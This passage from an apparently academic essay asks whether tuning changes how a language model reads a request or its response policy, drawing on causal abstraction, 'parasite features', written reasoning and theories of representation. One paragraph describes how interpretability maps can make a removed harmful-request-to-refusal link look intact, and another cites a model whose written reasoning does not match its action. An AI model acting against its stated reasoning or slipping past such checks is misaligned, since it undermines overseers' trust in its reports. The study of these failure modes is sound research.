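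If we define the task as whatever a tuned model actually does, the model solves it by definition. One algorithm could misread a request and respond normally to that misreading, while another could read it correctly and respond oddly. If both algorithms produce the model's outputs and the other assumptions hold, the model implements both, which makes a change in understanding harder to separate from a change in policy.

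Flexible maps have done this in experiments. In one task, a language model had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. Non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for the task almost perfectly with Pythia models whose weights were still random, and with small trained models that couldn't do the task. The maps must therefore have supplied much of the algorithm themselves. The alignment failed when the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

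Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively and counted the explanations that fit, rather than proving a general theorem. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and these circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each as logic gates. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network.

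As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, which might reduce it further, but they are also far larger, so we can't infer from these counts how many interpretations fit a language model.

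Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in these networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that is especially hard to resolve, in which a symmetry of the network swaps two minimal explanations, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally. One could instead give up on finding the true algorithm and keep whichever explanation is useful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this view, under which researchers can use a feature to predict and control a model without claiming that it is one of the model's real concepts. Researchers who took this view could still talk about readings and policies, but not claim that tuning had really changed one and not the other.

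### What restrictions on the maps can restore

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, since Sutter and colleagues note that their result doesn't arise for linear ones. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps aligned the algorithm well only late in training, roughly when the model learned the task. But a network may encode some information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

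*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with linear maps that can arise in a network with two unrelated directions, one that separates inputs by some property and another that changes the output. If the inputs are well enough separated, a linear map can join the two directions, so that exchanging the property between inputs appears to control the output. Under stricter assumptions, even a rotation can do this.

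They demonstrated the problem by making the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia 1B used a singular or plural verb, although verb number in English doesn't depend on gender. A more plausible case involved the carried digit in Llama 3.1 8B's two-digit sums. The map identified a two-dimensional part of the state that could change the tens digit as a carry should. But removing that part lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need that part, but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

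The same mistake could hide a change in response policy. A tuned model might still have one direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and another that produces refusals, but no longer use the first to set the second. A map trained to make exchanges succeed could connect the two, making the link that tuning had removed seem intact. *Parasite Features* offers a way to check for this. In its misleading cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output, whereas in a genuine case of verb agreement the two could line up, and each sentence already lay in the region for its correct verb form.

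Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which changes of description are safe when a network's variables are divided into blocks, one per concept. Recoding the values within a block is always safe, and so is moving variables to new positions, as long as the link between blocks and concepts moves with them. Any other one-to-one change of description breaks at least one abstraction that could be built on those blocks, though it may leave a particular one intact.

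One of their examples fits reading and policy well. Let r be 1 if a model reads a message as a rewrite request and 0 if it reads it as a question. Let p be 1 if its policy reverses the reading and 0 if it follows it. The model rewrites when exactly one of r and p is 1, that is, when r XOR p = 1. Now treat r′ = r XOR p as the reading instead. This description gives the same behaviour as the first, but the model now seems to read every message in the way that matches its action, and its policy reverses nothing.

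The two descriptions differ under intervention. Setting r to 0 makes r′ equal to p, so an operation that changes only the reading in the first description depends on the policy in the second. If the network keeps r and p in separate groups of neurons, overwriting one group is a clean operation only in the first description, which is a good reason to prefer it. But the theorem takes the blocks as given. Someone who starts with r′ and p as the blocks will find that setting r′ is the clean operation instead, so the choice between the descriptions has to rest on where the network stores the information.

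Researchers can recover more under stronger assumptions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) shows that if hidden factors depend linearly on the observed variables, and some other conditions hold, two equivalent models can differ only in each factor's scale and zero point. But the scale can be negative, so a high value might stand for "rewrite" in one model and "question" in the other. Researchers would still need labelled requests to tell which was which.

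### When the model writes down its interpretation

A model that reasons before answering might respond to "Can you make this shorter?" by first writing "The user wants a shorter version". What it writes next depends on this sentence, so the sentence is part of how the model interprets the request. It is also an output, and training can change it as it changes any other output. With t for the written reasoning,

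P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) · P(y | t, x).

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a response with reward r moves the weights in proportion to

r · [∇ log π(t | x) + ∇ log π(y | t, x)],

where ∇ gives the direction in weight space that makes the text more likely. A good final answer therefore reinforces the written interpretation as well as the response that follows it. Interpreting the request has become something the model does under a policy, so a strict division between reading and policy looks artificial.

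Recent experiments show that written reasoning can affect how well a model performs. Dong and colleagues found that it improved small models' judgments about tool use, and Dalton found that an earlier version of OLMo 3 did better at sums with a later version's reasoning than with its own. Neither study tracked what a model writes about an ambiguous request as training proceeds.

Researchers can also see where written reasoning ends, which they can't do with ordinary internal states, and they can swap it between versions of a model, as Dalton did. Suppose a model wrote "the user wants a rewrite" 60% of the time before training and always acted on what it wrote, and after training it rewrites 90% of the time. If the trained model still acts on what it writes, giving it the old version's reasoning should bring the rate back to 60%. If it writes the same things as before but now also rewrites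 in three quarters of the cases where it has written "question", the rate should stay at 90% after the swap.

Different reasoning may not mean a different reading of the request. The model had to process the request before it could write about it. Training may have left that processing unchanged and taught the model to write "the user wants a rewrite" because rewards tended to follow. Then there are two readings, one in the model's internal states at the end of the request and one in its written reasoning, and training changed only the second. The two can differ without contradiction, since people also revise their first impression of a request while thinking about it.

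A model can also write an interpretation that has no effect on what it does. Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 27B usually calculated the correct button to press, but then often pressed another. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that, for Millikan, the meaning of words comes from their function as social conventions and doesn't require a matching mental state. On this view, if a model writes "The user wants a shorter version", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning whether or not the model acts on it. To count the sentence as the model's reading of the instruction, we also need evidence that the model used it.

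### Readings relative to stated uses

Much of the doubt disappears if a claim about a reading specifies which uses it covers. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, define competence in this way. For each task T, they draw a graph G of the properties that should determine the answer. The subject's grammatical number should determine whether a verb is "is" or "are", for instance, but it shouldn't matter when the task is to name the category that orangutans belong to. They change a model's internal representation of these properties and compare its predictions with those of the graph:

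C_T(M | G) = E[S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))].

Here M is the model, do(z) sets the properties to chosen values, and S measures how similar the two predictions are on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can be competent at one task and not at another, and this requires no claim about what it understands in general.

A reading could be defined similarly. Researchers would choose a reference model, such as the base model, a list of questions, and a set of permitted interventions. Relative to these choices, two states would carry the same reading if the reference model's later layers produced the same answers from either state. The questions might include whether the user wants an edit and how long the reply should be. If a tuned model's state led to the same answer as the base model's state about the edit but a different answer about the length, the reading would have changed only with respect to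 length.

Different lists can lead to different verdicts, but the verdict isn't arbitrary, because anyone who makes the same choices should reach the same one. A practical weakness is that the reference model may be unable to use a tuned state that contains the relevant information.

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2025), Harding and Sharadin define capability without drawing boundaries inside the model. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this conditional account, a base model might be able to tell requests from questions even though it seldom does so in ordinary text, provided it would do so under suitable conditions. But it is hard to say what counts as trying for a program that continues text. The account also concerns what a model can do in general, so we can't use it to determine how a model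 interpreted a particular message.

The distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary. When Tsvilodub and colleagues held the decision rule fixed, about half the gap between two models that recommend flights remained. "About half" is a good answer if it helps predict what the models will do next. Geiger and colleagues make prediction central to their reply to the triviality results. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map that gives the right control, but they deny that every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs and after further training.

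Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, such as two matching shapes and two matching faces. If the child has learned the general rule, the child should also be able to apply it to arrows that point up or down. The same standard applies to a change in how a model responds to "Can you make this shorter?" If describing it as a change in how the model reads the request predicts how the change carries over to other requests, and describing it as a change in policy doesn't, that is a reason to prefer the first description even though both fit the original data.

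Two descriptions might still make the same predictions for every input and every further round of training that anyone cares about, in which case the choice between them would be a matter of convenience.

### An instruction state that gains a role

Suppose a base model already has a state that distinguishes "give the antonym" from "give the comparative", but that state selects a pathway in the later layers only after tuning. Bigoulaeva and colleagues proposed something like this for OLMo 2, though their evidence was mixed. In such a case, it is unclear whether the model has learned to understand the instruction or only to respond to it.

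Baker and colleagues distinguish three views of representation, which differ on whether the base model already represented the instruction. If a state represents whatever it carries information about, it did. The same is probably true if the information has to be useful and in a usable format, since researchers often take a linear probe's success as a sign that it is. If the model must actually use the information, the representation appears only with tuning.

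Geiger and colleagues take the more demanding view. The criteria they adopt for representation require that a state carry information about a property, that the system use that information for the task, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Before tuning, a wrong value in the unused state would cause no error in following the instruction, so it is hard to see what would count as misrepresentation.

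| Account | Before tuning | What tuning taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation as information | The state represents the instruction | To respond |
| Representation as usable information | It does, if later layers could use the format | To respond |
| Representation as used information | It only carries information | To understand |
| Millikan's consumers | It has no such meaning unless something already uses it | To understand, if nothing did |
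| Yetman's four conditions | Undecided | Undecided |
| Davidson's interpreter | Behaviour fits several combinations of belief and preference | Either |
| Harding and Sharadin's capability | The model has it if it would succeed when it "tried" | To respond, if it had it |

Yetman's row is undecided because Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. The tuned model's state may well meet all four. The base model's state fails at least the condition about causal role, but that doesn't mean the state represents nothing.

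Shea's theory favours describing the change as learning to understand, because the state acquires its role through feedback. But it is harder to say when the state acquires its meaning. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that theories like Millikan's explain what a state means in a system already organised to use it, but not how that organisation first arises. These theories therefore don't explain how an unused state becomes a used one.

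The accounts mostly agree about what happened inside the model but differ on whether to call it understanding. Some of the verdicts could still change if the base model already used the state in a way the tests missed. It may have done so, because pretraining rewards predicting text, and plenty of that text contains instructions followed by suitable answers. Researchers could remove the state from the base model and measure how well the model predicts exercise books, recipes and exam papers. If its predictions got worse, something in the base model was already using the state, and on Millikan's theory tuning would have given a new use to a state that already meant something. If its predictions didn't change, the theories that require use would imply that the base model had information about the instruction but did not yet understand it.
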